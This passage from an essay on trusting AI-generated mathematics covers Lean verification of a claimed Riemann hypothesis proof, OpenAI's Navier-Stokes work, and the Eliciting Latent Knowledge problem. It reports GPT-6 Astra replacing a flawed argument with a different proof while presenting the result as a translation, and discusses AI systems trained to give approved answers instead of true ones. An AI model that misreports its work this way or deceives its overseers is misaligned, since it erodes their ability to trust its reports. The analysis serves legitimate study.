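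A small change could spoil this statement. If somebody added the condition that s must be a real number, the theorem would be true and Lean would accept a proof, but we would learn almost nothing from it, because mathematicians already know that zeta has no real zeros besides the trivial ones. An author can also keep the wording but change the definitions behind it. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that it is easy to write a complicated formula and name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, or to redefine the whole numbers so that a statement only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

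No software can rule out a mistake in the statement, since only people know what they meant. But the risk is low here because the statement is one line long, predates the proof, and was written by people with nothing to gain from a loophole. Mathlib also contains proofs of familiar facts about its zeta function, such as zeta(2) = π²/6, which a wrong definition would be unlikely to satisfy.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules, the separate files that make up the proof, compiled without error. By the next day, dozens of other people had compiled them too and got identical exported proofs. This rules out a broken or incomplete release and makes it very unlikely that a faulty computer produced the result. It does little to catch a dishonest author, since the fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also compiles.

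To check that the code proved Mathlib's statement of the theorem and not a similar one, community members wrote a separate file, the challenge, that imports only Mathlib and states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. A program, Comparator, then checks that the submitted theorem is the same as the one in the challenge. Lean's *Comparator* describes the program as a judge for Lean proofs, and the program can run an independent kernel as well as the standard one. A second program, con-leche, did the comparison separately. Sutherland also confirmed that all 8,322 Mathlib files in the build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, so nobody had altered a definition in them.

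Sutherland checked five theorems, including the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for a family called Dirichlet L-functions. All five matched the challenge and passed. But the community certified only the classical hypothesis, so anyone who wants to use the wider result should first have a specialist read its formal statement.

**Flaws in Lean.** The proof was built with Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions in which the string trick works. But Sutherland found that the five theorems depend only on the three standard axioms, which rules out both the string trick and `sorry`.

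What remains is the chance that the kernel accepted a false step. Lean's kernel has had bugs, like any other software. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* admits that having one computer mark another's homework sounds circular, and replies that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, which are unlikely to share a bug. A June 2026 presentation from Lean (2026) lists C++ for the standard kernel, Rust for nanoda and Lean itself for lean4lean. These are the results in Sutherland's log at 22:05 UTC on the day of the release:

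| Checker | Written in | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's standard kernel | C++ | every module | accepted all 175,187 |
| nanoda | Rust | the full exported proof | accepted after about 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche | Lean | the full exported proof | accepted after about 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Lean | every module | accepted all, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |

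By then, neither the standard kernel's check of the exported proof nor the full Comparator run had finished. Older versions of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, had neither accepted nor rejected the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, the standard kernel and con-ron had also accepted the proof by the next day.

The exported file matters because Lean is a full programming language, and its source files can run programs while they compile. In theory, such a program could interfere with the check. The export is a plain list of definitions and proof terms, about 62 gigabytes in size, and can't run programs.

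These checkers are not fully independent. Two of them are written in Lean, so a fault in Lean's compiler could affect both, and they all apply the same logical rules. If those rules were inconsistent, every correct checker would accept the same false proof. To address this, con-leche and con-ron come with a formal proof that neither can accept a false proof as long as ordinary set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent.

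Suppose a sceptic believes that only one in 10,000 claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis is right, which seems generous after 167 years of failed ones. Before any check, the odds that a given proof is right are 1 to 9,999. To reach 99% confidence, or odds of 99 to 1, the check must multiply those odds by about 990,000. A check that accepts every right proof would then need a false acceptance rate of about one in a million. Human referees are far less reliable than that on a long argument. Three independent checkers that each accepted one false proof in 1,000 would all accept the same false proof only about one time in a billion. Even if shared faults made that rate several hundred times higher, it would still be low enough.

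The proof's length is also an informal reason to doubt that it exploits a bug. Someone who finds a contradiction in Lean can prove anything in a few lines, as Trail of Bits did, and doesn't need to write 17 million. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of something being wrong was "approximately zero", which seems fair for the classical statement.

### Claude Code ran the checks

According to his log, Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets Claude write and run commands on a computer. A model from the same family had written much of the proof, which would seem to make agreement between them worthless.

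Sutherland used Claude to run other programs and record their output. Asking Claude whether the proof was right would have provided little or no evidence, because two copies of a model share most of their mistakes. Nanoda, one of the programs, gives the same result on the same file whoever runs it, and it isn't a language model that somebody could persuade.

Claude could still have run a program on the wrong file or misreported a result, but the log makes such errors fairly easy to catch. It lists a digital fingerprint for each important file, which would change if the file did, and gives the commands for repeating the main checks. Anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory and a fast enough machine can run con-leche in a few minutes. So Claude's involvement is a reason not to rely on the log alone, but it hardly weakens the overall verdict, which is based on many people's runs. Claude's involvement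 would matter much more if each run took a year and only one laboratory could afford it.

### From human proofs to code

Before the Riemann release, the largest machine-checked proof was of Fermat's Last Theorem, which nobody doubted. Andrew Wiles published his proof in 1995, in a 129-page paper that took months to verify. Buzzard had led an effort to formalise the theorem in Lean since 2024, on a five-year grant. In 2026 Claude formalised it in 11 days, working largely by itself, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. De Moura told Superinteressante that Buzzard had laughed in April when somebody asked whether AI would help.

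The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of code and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, and that the final proof used 29,500 of them. Buzzard compiled the code himself. He said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, and he is clearly right as far as the truth of the theorem goes. But the result does show that AI systems can produce code on this scale that passes the check, which made it a useful rehearsal for the Riemann proof.

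This kind of work is called autoformalisation, the translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language by an AI system. Adam Mickiewicz University's course notes, *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, distinguish between translating statements and translating proofs. When the system translates a statement, the hard part is keeping its meaning. When it translates a proof, the kernel checks only that the code contains a valid proof of the theorem, which might have little to do with the proof that somebody wrote down.

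This hardly matters for Fermat's Last Theorem, since people want to know about the theorem and already trust Wiles's argument. It matters much more for a reference work. The start-up Axiom Math says that its AI agents have formalised the Stacks Project, an online work on algebra and geometry that mathematicians have been writing since 2005. According to Mehta in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, its 7,654 pages became about 16 million lines of Lean. People will cite individual results from it, so each one has to match the original. If a definition in the middle were slightly off, Lean would still accept the theorems built on it, but they would be about something other than what the original defined.

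### Two claims about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity and pressure of a fluid change over time. Whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly will always continue to do so is an open problem, and the Clay Institute offers a million dollars for solving this one too. If the motion doesn't stay smooth, some quantity, such as the velocity, grows without limit in a finite time, which is called blow-up.

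On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that blow-up can happen, and published a paper and Lean code. Hours earlier, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had released their own results, which built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Lean played a major role in both projects.

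The two claims are about different equations. Alpöge and Buckmaster proved blow-up for three related systems, in each case with a smooth outside force pushing the fluid. One of these is the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, a fluid's internal friction. They believed they could also prove blow-up for a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened friction, but they held that paper back because Lean had not finished checking it. OpenAI's theorem is about the Navier–Stokes equations themselves, where friction tends to smooth out the violent motion that blow-up requires. Hindustan Times reports that this theorem also allows an outside force. OpenAI also claimed blow-up for the Euler equations with no outside force.

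Whether OpenAI has solved the famous problem depends on which version of it counts. The Clay institute's official description lets anyone trying to prove breakdown choose a smooth force, within certain limits, while anyone trying to prove that flows stay smooth must do so without a force. Read literally, this means a forced blow-up can count. But many people would regard the unforced question as the real one, and a theorem about forced flow leaves that open. De Moura says that volunteers checked OpenAI's code with checkers they had built themselves and that it passed. Superinteressante calls the proof logically impeccable but adds that mathematicians still argue over whether it answers the original question. More checking by software wouldn't settle this, because they disagree about which statement needed proving. A critic raises a similar objection to OpenAI's October claim about Yang–Mills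 theory, arguing in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the press release claimed more than the code proves.

### When the code and the paper prove different things

OpenAI described its Lean code as a formalisation of the results in its paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that Lean has not checked the paper, though a reader might well conclude from OpenAI's description that it has.

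Their first example is the theorem that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Here is a bad proof. The roots are −1, counted twice, and 1, counted once, so p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², and both factors are nonnegative when x is at least −1.

Almost everything in that proof is wrong. At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1, but the proof's factorisation gives (−1)(1)² = −1. Its first factor, x − 1, is negative whenever x is below 1. The correct factorisation is p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1), with the double root at 1. A square is never negative, and x + 1 is not negative when x is at least −1, so the theorem is still true.

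Bastounis and colleagues gave the bad proof to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asked it to write the argument in Lean. Instead, it worked out the correct roots and returned a correct proof, which compiled. Someone who saw only that the "translation" had compiled might conclude that the original argument was sound. The system's workflow encourages this substitution. The system drafts code, runs Lean, and revises until Lean accepts the result. No step compares the code with the original argument, so if the argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by replacing it.

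They then found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's work. Lemma 8.6 of the paper is about undoing a certain derivative. Given a smooth function F of two periodic variables, whose average is zero, the task is to find the function φ, also with average zero, that satisfies

(√2 − 1) ∂φ/∂y₁ + ∂φ/∂y₂ = F.

We can write F as a sum of waves, each with a frequency k = (k₁, k₂), and solve for one wave at a time. This means dividing each wave's coefficient by a multiple of (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. Because √2 is irrational, that number is zero only at the zero frequency. But it can get very small at other frequencies, so the division can make a wave much larger, in the worst case by a factor proportional to the size of k.

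The lemma bounds the first m derivatives of φ in terms of derivatives of F. In the paper, m + 4 derivatives of F are enough. In the Lean code, the corresponding result requires m + 5. The difference comes from a choice about how to add up the waves:

- Taking m derivatives of φ multiplies a wave of frequency k by up to |k|ᵐ, and the division costs one more factor of |k|.
- If F has m + 4 well-behaved derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴, so the terms to add up shrink like 1/|k|³.
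- In two dimensions, the number of frequencies of size about r grows in proportion to r. The total then behaves like the sum of r × 1/r³ = 1/r², which is finite.
- The Lean proof uses terms that shrink like 1/|k|⁴ instead, so it needs one more derivative of F.

By this count the paper's version also looks right, and nobody has shown that it isn't. But it is a stronger claim than the one Lean checked, so the certificate does not cover it. The difference probably doesn't affect the main theorem, because the functions involved are smooth, with derivatives of every order, and the Lean proof evidently reaches its conclusion with the weaker estimate.

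The second mismatch is more substantial. To show that a certain solution is unique, the paper bounds the effect of pressure near the edge of a large region. Its bound depends on a measure of the size of the velocity there. The bound in the Lean code also depends on how fast the velocity changes from place to place, and Bastounis and colleagues say that one can't derive the paper's bound from it. The paper also cites a published theorem about a standard operation in analysis, while the code uses a simpler fact about the same operation and supplies the rest of the argument elsewhere. The arguments may differ only because a paper can cite a textbook, whereas everything in Lean must be proved.

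Bastounis and colleagues found these examples by asking GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies, telling it in the prompt that they were worried about specific passages. A leading question like that encourages a model to agree. However, they compared the paper's formulas with the code and traced where the two differ, so their findings do not depend on the model's opinion. They have much less evidence for their prediction that OpenAI's Euler proof will have similar problems, since they only looked at that proof briefly.

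They also don't claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. But they don't think the code verifies the written proof, which in their view still needs ordinary peer review. This seems right, as long as readers keep track of what they want to use. A physicist who needs to know whether forced blow-up is possible can rely on the code. A mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 for another problem, where F might have exactly m + 4 derivatives, should check the argument by hand, because the code doesn't certify it.

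Alpöge's release avoids this problem because he published no written proof that could differ from the code, but that also leaves people nothing to read and understand. The problem will return as soon as somebody writes an explanation. Bastounis and colleagues point out that translating the code back into English raises the same difficulty, because somebody then has to check that the English matches the code.

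### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues go further and claim that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. They measure its difficulty against the halting problem, the problem of determining, for any computer program, whether it will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do this for every program.

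Some problems are harder still, and mathematicians rank them by how many limits a computation would need to solve them. The halting problem needs one. A computer can run a program, guess that it never stops, and change the guess if it does. The guess will end up right, but while the program is still running, nobody can tell from the run whether the guess is final. Harder problems need a limit of such limits, and each further level adds another. According to Bastounis and colleagues, resolving ambiguities in mathematical text lies above every finite level of this ranking.

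Ambiguity can be this hard because whether a phrase makes sense can depend on a mathematical fact. For example, if a program never stops, the phrase "let n be the number of steps this program takes before it stops" doesn't define a number, and a translator has to treat the sentence differently. A translator that always got this right would have solved the halting problem. Phrases that depend on harder facts make the translator's task harder still.

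This result rules out a single method that translates every possible text correctly. It doesn't imply that any particular paper is hard to translate, or that translators will often fail. Similarly, no method can determine for every program whether it stops (the halting problem), but people often prove that particular programs do, and Lean normally requires such a proof before an author can use a recursive function in a theorem. The limit would also apply to human translators, if they are no more powerful than computers in this respect, yet mathematicians understand each other's papers reasonably well.

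The paper's meaning was clear in both of the mismatches in OpenAI's work, so undecidable phrases didn't cause them either. The system proved something else because that was enough. Better incentives could fix much of this. A developer could require the code to contain each numbered lemma of the paper exactly as stated, and compare them one at a time, much as Comparator did for the Riemann hypothesis. Someone would still have to confirm that each formal lemma means the same as the written one. This is tedious for a paper with a hundred lemmas, but specialists can do it, and it takes far less work than checking the proofs. This check would have caught the missing derivative in Lemma 8.6.

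## Is a correct answer enough if nobody understands it?

Almost nobody doubted the Riemann hypothesis, so mathematicians learned little from the certificate. "We really wanted to know why it was true," Maynard said, according to Hindustan Times. Alpöge's code leaves very little doubt that the hypothesis is true, but he admits that he can't yet fully explain why.

### What a proof offers besides certainty

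A smaller result from 2026 shows what is missing, because in that case people did find most of the explanation. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn one list of complex numbers into another by polynomial formulas. It says that if such a map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place, it never sends any two points to the same place. Anthropic's model Fable helped to disprove this in three dimensions, with a map that sends x, y and z to these three numbers:

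- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The formula's Jacobian determinant, a standard calculation, is −2 everywhere. Because it is never zero, the formula always sends neighbouring points to different places. Yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can confirm this with pencil and paper, but there seems to be no obvious way to arrive at the formula. Terence Tao calls it a "massive miracle" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, because the determinant could have contained 1,329 other terms, all of which cancel.

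Tao then explains most of how the counterexample works. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors A, B and C, so three different pairs give the same cubic, namely A and BC, B and AC, and C and AB. But neighbouring pairs give different cubics if the two polynomials in each pair have no root in common and a rule fixes how constants are split between them, because a small change can't turn the linear polynomial's root into one of the other two. The counterexample is this multiplication, restricted to a suitable three-dimensional set of pairs and written in different coordinates. Tao can verify that this set behaves like ordinary three-dimensional space, but he has no fully satisfying geometric reason for it.

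The explanation shows why three points collide and suggests things to try next, such as multiplying polynomials of other degrees, but it doesn't make the counterexample any more certain. Methods like this often outlast the result they came from. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Niels Henrik Abel's original proof that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of degree five. Évariste Galois's way of explaining the same fact transformed algebra.

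People who understand an argument are also more likely to notice when it proves something other than what was asked. Anyone who knows what the outside force does in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof can see why it matters whether the theorem allows one. Alpöge and Buckmaster have since claimed a proof of blow-up with no outside force. According to Hindustan Times, their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released.

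If all we have is a machine-checked proof, we can be certain the theorem is true, but we won't know why until somebody works out the reason from the proof. We can still reuse some of the methods, since another Lean project can import a theorem without anyone knowing how its proof works. But nobody will think of using an idea in a distant field if they don't know the idea exists.

### Should Alpöge have waited?

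Brian Conrad of Stanford told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand, Hindustan Times reported. The objection is understandable, because an author normally answers questions about a proof, and those answers can matter more than how well it is written. Grigori Perelman gave little more than an outline of his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, but his answers to experts' questions satisfied them after a few months, according to the mathbabe blog post *the abc conjecture has not been proved* (2012). Alpöge can't answer such questions about the parts that Claude worked out.

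In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), on his blog Persiflage, Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defends the release, although he keeps telling students that understanding is the goal and that mathematics is "not a race to be the first to prove something by button pressing". He writes that a proof and the understanding of it are now "two quite different things", and he thinks work on the hypothesis can now begin. He borrows the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book. In that image, Alpöge found the volume with the proof in it and took it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the traditional sense.

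Alpöge's own reason was more practical. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he wrote that he couldn't produce anything readable and didn't want a "slop writeup" attached to this problem. He also said that the 250,000-page draft many newspapers had reported was a joke.

Alpöge's announcement hints at the idea behind the proof, in a passage that thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematicians long ago proved an analogue of the hypothesis for systems called function fields. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, relies on multiplicity, the number of times a root is repeated, which is hard to imitate with whole numbers. Drawing on ideas from a simpler problem, Alpöge and Claude tried a chain of constructions called theta lifts, each of which imitates multiplicity. Claude suggested using √X links to study the primes up to X, or 1,000 links for primes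 up to a million. A specialist might be able to start from that, but it is far from an explanation. Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof massively.

Computational Complexity observes that authors now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in an explainable way. This practice gives some support to Conrad, because it lets an author take credit and leave the explaining to others. But if Alpöge had waited, the proof would have had one reader instead of hundreds. He also said openly which parts he didn't understand, so on balance Calegari seems right.

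### Digesting a proof

OpenAI published a paper with its Navier–Stokes code, but it hasn't done much to help people understand the proof. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Maynard says it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his own research, says that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much", though it could help the field after serious rewriting. He complains that it doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. Buckmaster calls it "terribly written", but he was working on a rival proof and admits that his own rushed paper wasn't very well written either. All three spoke within about two weeks of the release, which is early to judge a 166-page paper.

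AI involvement alone doesn't explain the difficulty. According to Gamburd's *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), Buckmaster and Alpöge used AI heavily for their earlier results on fluids, yet Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao in a half-hour phone call.

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) uses the term "proof digestion" for the work of turning a correct proof into one that people can use. He divides solving a problem into five stages. Someone finds a proof, someone verifies it, and someone writes it up clearly. Other mathematicians then absorb it into their own work, and finally it enters the textbooks in its most natural form, which may look nothing like the first proof. AI has sped up the first two stages far more than the others, and Tao expects "proof indigestion" as results pile up after the second stage. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI released 706 results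 at once in October. If each one took two weeks to work through, a single specialist would need 27 years.

Better writing by AI would help, but Tao thinks a proof can also be too smooth. When human authors struggle with a step, they tend to leave traces, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. Tao learned how the mathematician Jean Bourgain thought by working through his difficult papers. A polished AI text may make the hard step look as easy as the routine ones, which makes it hard to learn from even though it is pleasant to read.

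*The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) doubts that digestion is much of a role for people. It says that checking a flood of AI papers doesn't sound prestigious, and that Tao's account of the Jacobian counterexample was itself a report of AI-generated thoughts. Tao disclosed only that he used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations. Even if the chatbot had supplied every idea, it would matter more whether Tao can now explain the argument and answer questions about it. The point about prestige is harder to answer, because Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for exposition and refereeing, which suggests that they don't yet.

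### Two older proofs that needed computers

Mathematicians have accepted proofs that depend on computers before, including one of the four-colour theorem. They had earlier accepted a proof of the same theorem that didn't use a computer, which Alfred Kempe published in 1879. Percy Heawood found a mistake in it 11 years later.

In 1976 Appel and Haken returned to Kempe's general strategy. They drew up a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed that any smallest map needing five colours would have to contain one of them. They also showed, for each arrangement, that a map containing it needs only four colours if every smaller map does. So no smallest map needing five colours can exist, and therefore no map needs five. A computer checked the individual arrangements. Haken said in 1978 that it could have printed the full proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?"

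Gamburd argues that people accepted this because the strategy was human and the machine's part of the work was "tedious rather than deep". That is probably most of the explanation, although it also helped that another team published a simpler proof in 1997 using its own programs.

The referees of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture could follow his strategy but could not check every calculation, so they were only 99% certain it was correct. The *Annals* still published the proof in 2005, nine years before a formal check by software removed the remaining doubt. Aaronson's *Death of proof greatly exaggerated* repeats a story that the journal refused to publish a mixture of mathematics and code, but adds that this isn't exactly what happened.

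In both cases, people knew roughly why the theorem was true before they were certain that it was. The Riemann proof reversed that order. The older cases are therefore good reason to trust a machine with the tedious parts, but weaker reason to accept a result that nobody can explain.

### Does understanding make a result more certain?

Tao proposes that authors should not publish a result unless they can show that they are able to give a clear, expert-level talk on it. Under this rule, a proof that no human can properly explain is incomplete, even if software has verified it. The blog mathbabe went further in 2012, about Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about how whole numbers add and multiply. It said that he had not proved the conjecture "even if the stuff in his manuscript is correct", because a proof requires that somebody else understand it.

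Experts were the only check on Mochizuki's argument at the time, because no machine had checked it, so their failure to follow it was a good reason not to believe the result. The same failure would be a much weaker reason not to believe a theorem that several independent programs have accepted.

Suppose a certified theorem has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false because of a fault in the checkers, and a 1 in 100 chance of having a formal statement that doesn't match what people meant. The total risk is about 1%. A specialist who works through the proof and catches nine in ten errors of either kind would cut the risk to about 0.1%, and nearly all of that improvement comes from catching wrong statements. The specialist's work would therefore add little for the Riemann hypothesis, which has a one-line statement that experts vetted in advance, but it could add a lot for a new theory with hundreds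 of unfamiliar definitions.

Understanding is also less reliable than it feels, as Kempe's readers found out. Scholze knew his own proof better than anyone and still had "small lingering doubts" about it. According to Lean's presentation, the team that formalised the proof verified and simplified it without fully understanding it, using the software as a guide. This is encouraging for the Riemann code because it suggests that people can start with something a machine has checked and make it clearer.

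Gamburd thinks this misses the real danger. He concedes that mathematicians often accept results they haven't read, but he compares such a result to a promissory note, which anyone with the training could redeem by reading the proof. A proof too long or strange for anyone to read would have to be taken on faith, on the authority of Lean and the company that owns the AI. This seems overstated as an argument about truth, because people outside Anthropic repeated the Riemann checks with programs that Anthropic doesn't control, so nobody has to take the company's word. But he has a point about understanding. If only a company's model can answer questions about a proof, mathematicians who want to know why it works may have to depend on that company.

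Insisting on an explanation could also mean giving up some truths for good. Timothy Chow, in *"Mere" correctness of a proof*, gives the example of checkers, which is a draw when both sides play perfectly. Some families of short theorems provably can't all have short proofs, and he sees no reason to rule out a beautiful theorem with no explanatory proof. Tao could reasonably decline to publish such a theorem as finished work, but it would be odd to refuse to believe it.

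For a certified theorem with a simple statement, understanding why it is true is a benefit mostly separate from knowing that it is true. Most mathematicians still want that understanding, and they can fairly say that work on the Riemann hypothesis isn't finished without it.

### Where a result stops holding

People can safely use a theorem without understanding why it is true, because its statement lists the conditions under which it holds. Outside mathematics, there is usually no complete list of such conditions.

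Doctors can manage without explanations to some extent. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without an agreed account of how it works. They measure its level in patients' blood because the helpful dose is close to the harmful one. Doctors learned to take that precaution from experience with many patients, and they don't have that experience with a new drug.

Suppose an AI system proposes a drug, and a trial in 3,000 adults shows that it works, although nobody knows how. If the researchers excluded people with kidney disease, doctors can't tell from the trial whether the drug is safe for those patients. A larger trial with the same exclusion wouldn't help. The drug may also interact with other medicines. A patient who takes two of 20 common drugs could be on any of 190 pairs, and no trial will test them all.

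Knowing how the body clears a drug helps researchers predict which patients outside the trial it might harm. If they know that the kidneys remove the drug, they can expect it to build up in people whose kidneys work badly, and try a lower dose. If a liver enzyme breaks the drug down, they know to worry about other medicines that block the enzyme. Without such knowledge, the safest course is to give the drug only to people like those in the trial and to watch them closely.

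The explanation has to be right. In the 1980s doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were a warning sign of sudden death. The reasoning was plausible and the drugs did suppress the heartbeats, but in 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that patients on two of the drugs died more often than those on a placebo. An AI system could offer an equally plausible mechanism for its drug, and researchers would have to test that mechanism too.

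## Does success on known questions carry over to unknown ones?

Like a drug trial, an AI system's track record covers only the cases that somebody could test. People who trust that record on a question whose answer nobody knows are assuming, as scientists have before, that whatever makes the system right when they can check it also works when they can't.

### Telescopes and thermometers

In August 1609 Galileo led Venetian senators up a bell tower and showed them distant ships through his telescope. They could check what they saw by waiting a couple of hours until the ships were close enough to see with the naked eye. The following January he turned a better telescope on Jupiter and saw what he took to be moons, which nobody could check in the same way. Martin Horky, who looked through Galileo's telescope in Bologna that April, complained that it worked wonderfully on earth but misled when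 pointed at the sky, where it showed single stars as double.

This was a reasonable complaint, since early lenses did produce false images and Kepler didn't publish a good theory of the telescope until 1611. Tests on ships alone couldn't resolve it, but the sky allowed some other checks. The spots beside Jupiter moved regularly, so Galileo could calculate their orbits, and anyone could check whether a moon appeared where it should. A flaw in the glass would have put similar spots beside other bright objects. Within about a year, Kepler and the Jesuit astronomers in Rome had also seen the moons, and the Jesuits had built their own telescopes.

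The first makers of thermometers had no standard to test them against. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, they had to know the true temperature, which required a thermometer they already trusted. Hasok Chang, a philosopher of science, explains in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how scientists got out of this circle. They started from the sense of touch, which can tell hot from cold, and built instruments that mostly agreed with it. When the instruments proved more consistent than touch, scientists used them to correct touch, and later built better instruments to correct the first ones.

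In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault added a test that didn't require anyone to know the true temperature. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other over their whole range. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much more closely. This couldn't prove that the air thermometers were right, but it was a good reason to reject the mercury ones.

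Chang also describes an extrapolation that failed. In the winter of 1734–35 the explorer Johann Georg Gmelin recorded −120 °F in Siberia with a mercury thermometer. Mercury freezes at about −38 °F and shrinks when it freezes, which nobody knew at the time. The thermometer had been accurate at every temperature people had tested, so Gmelin could not have predicted the error from its past performance.

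Some of what justified the successful extrapolations also applies to AI systems. A proof checker or a later experiment can test some frontier answers directly, as the moons' orbits tested the telescope. People can also adapt Regnault's test by putting the same question to a system in several ways and distrusting it if the answers differ. But there is no theory of language models that tells people when to expect a wrong answer, the way Kepler's optics told them when to expect a false image. Developers also replace their models every few months, so by the time a model has a long track record, few people usually still use it.

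Unlike lenses, AI systems are trained on questions with known answers, and developers reward answers that people approve or that match an answer key. A good record on similar questions shows that this training worked, but the system could have learned either to work out what is true or to predict which answers would be approved.

### Two systems that no test can separate

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described two of these ways in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It controls the vault's machinery and has learned to predict what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. People who watch the video will think the diamond is safe. The system may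 well have represented the theft internally, because it had to work out what would happen in the vault to predict the video. The problem is how to get the system to reveal this latent knowledge.

The obvious method is to add a component that answers questions in English, and to train it on cases where people know for certain what happened to the diamond. Training could produce a "direct translator", which reads what happened from the system's internal state and puts it into words, or a "human simulator", which works out what a careful person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. In every training case a careful person would be right, so both components give the same answers and get full marks. Their answers differ only in cases where people are fooled, and nobody can mark the answers in those cases.

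The truthful component and the simulator are equally likely to get a perfect score on 1,000 checkable questions, so a perfect score doesn't change the odds between them, just as agreement from the guru's followers didn't change the odds in Goldman's example. Correct answers to a million more questions of the same kind wouldn't change them either.

Giving the human judges better instruments and more time would expose a simulator that imitated the old judges, but training against the new judges could produce one that imitates them instead. The same problem would then remain for questions the new judges can't check. Favouring simpler components might not select the translator either, because nobody knows whether it is simpler than the simulator. Imitating a person sounds complicated, but the translator has to match human words to a machine's concepts, which may be very different from ours.

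Mistakes in the answer key make the problem worse, because training will then favour the simulator over the truthful component. If experts are wrong about 2% of the training questions, the truthful component scores 98% and the simulator can score 100%. On the faulty question about speculative decoding in *Humanity's Last Exam*, for example, a system would have earned the mark by guessing what the question's author believed.

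If the argument is right, an AI system with a perfect record on diseases that specialists already understand might still explain an unexplained disease by giving the answer those specialists would find most convincing, whether or not it is true.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu apply a worst-case standard, counting a training method as a failure if it could plausibly produce the simulator. They don't claim that this outcome is likely. Their argument shows that tests on checkable questions can't rule out a simulator, but not how often training produces one. A real system might also be truthful about mathematics but tell people what they expect to hear about politics.

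### Learning from weak teachers and easy questions

Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule, yet people and machines do learn rules that work on new cases. Which rule a neural network learns is partly an empirical question. Researchers can study it by withholding some answers they know during training, then using those answers to test the network.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI let a small model play the part of the human teacher. The small model, about as capable as GPT-2, labelled the training examples and made many mistakes. Burns and colleagues trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels and then marked it against the real answers. If GPT-4 had simply learned to imitate its teacher, it would have done no better than the teacher. They measured the

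share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On ordinary language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between GPT-2 and itself, and nearly 80% when the training also rewarded it for being confident where it disagreed with its teacher. It recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer. Burns and colleagues also point out that their set-up may make the problem look easier than it is. GPT-4 had little practice at imitating GPT-2's mistakes, whereas its training text is full of human ones. Models can therefore probably learn to imitate human judgments more easily than GPT-2's, so these results leave much of the latent-knowledge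 argument unanswered.

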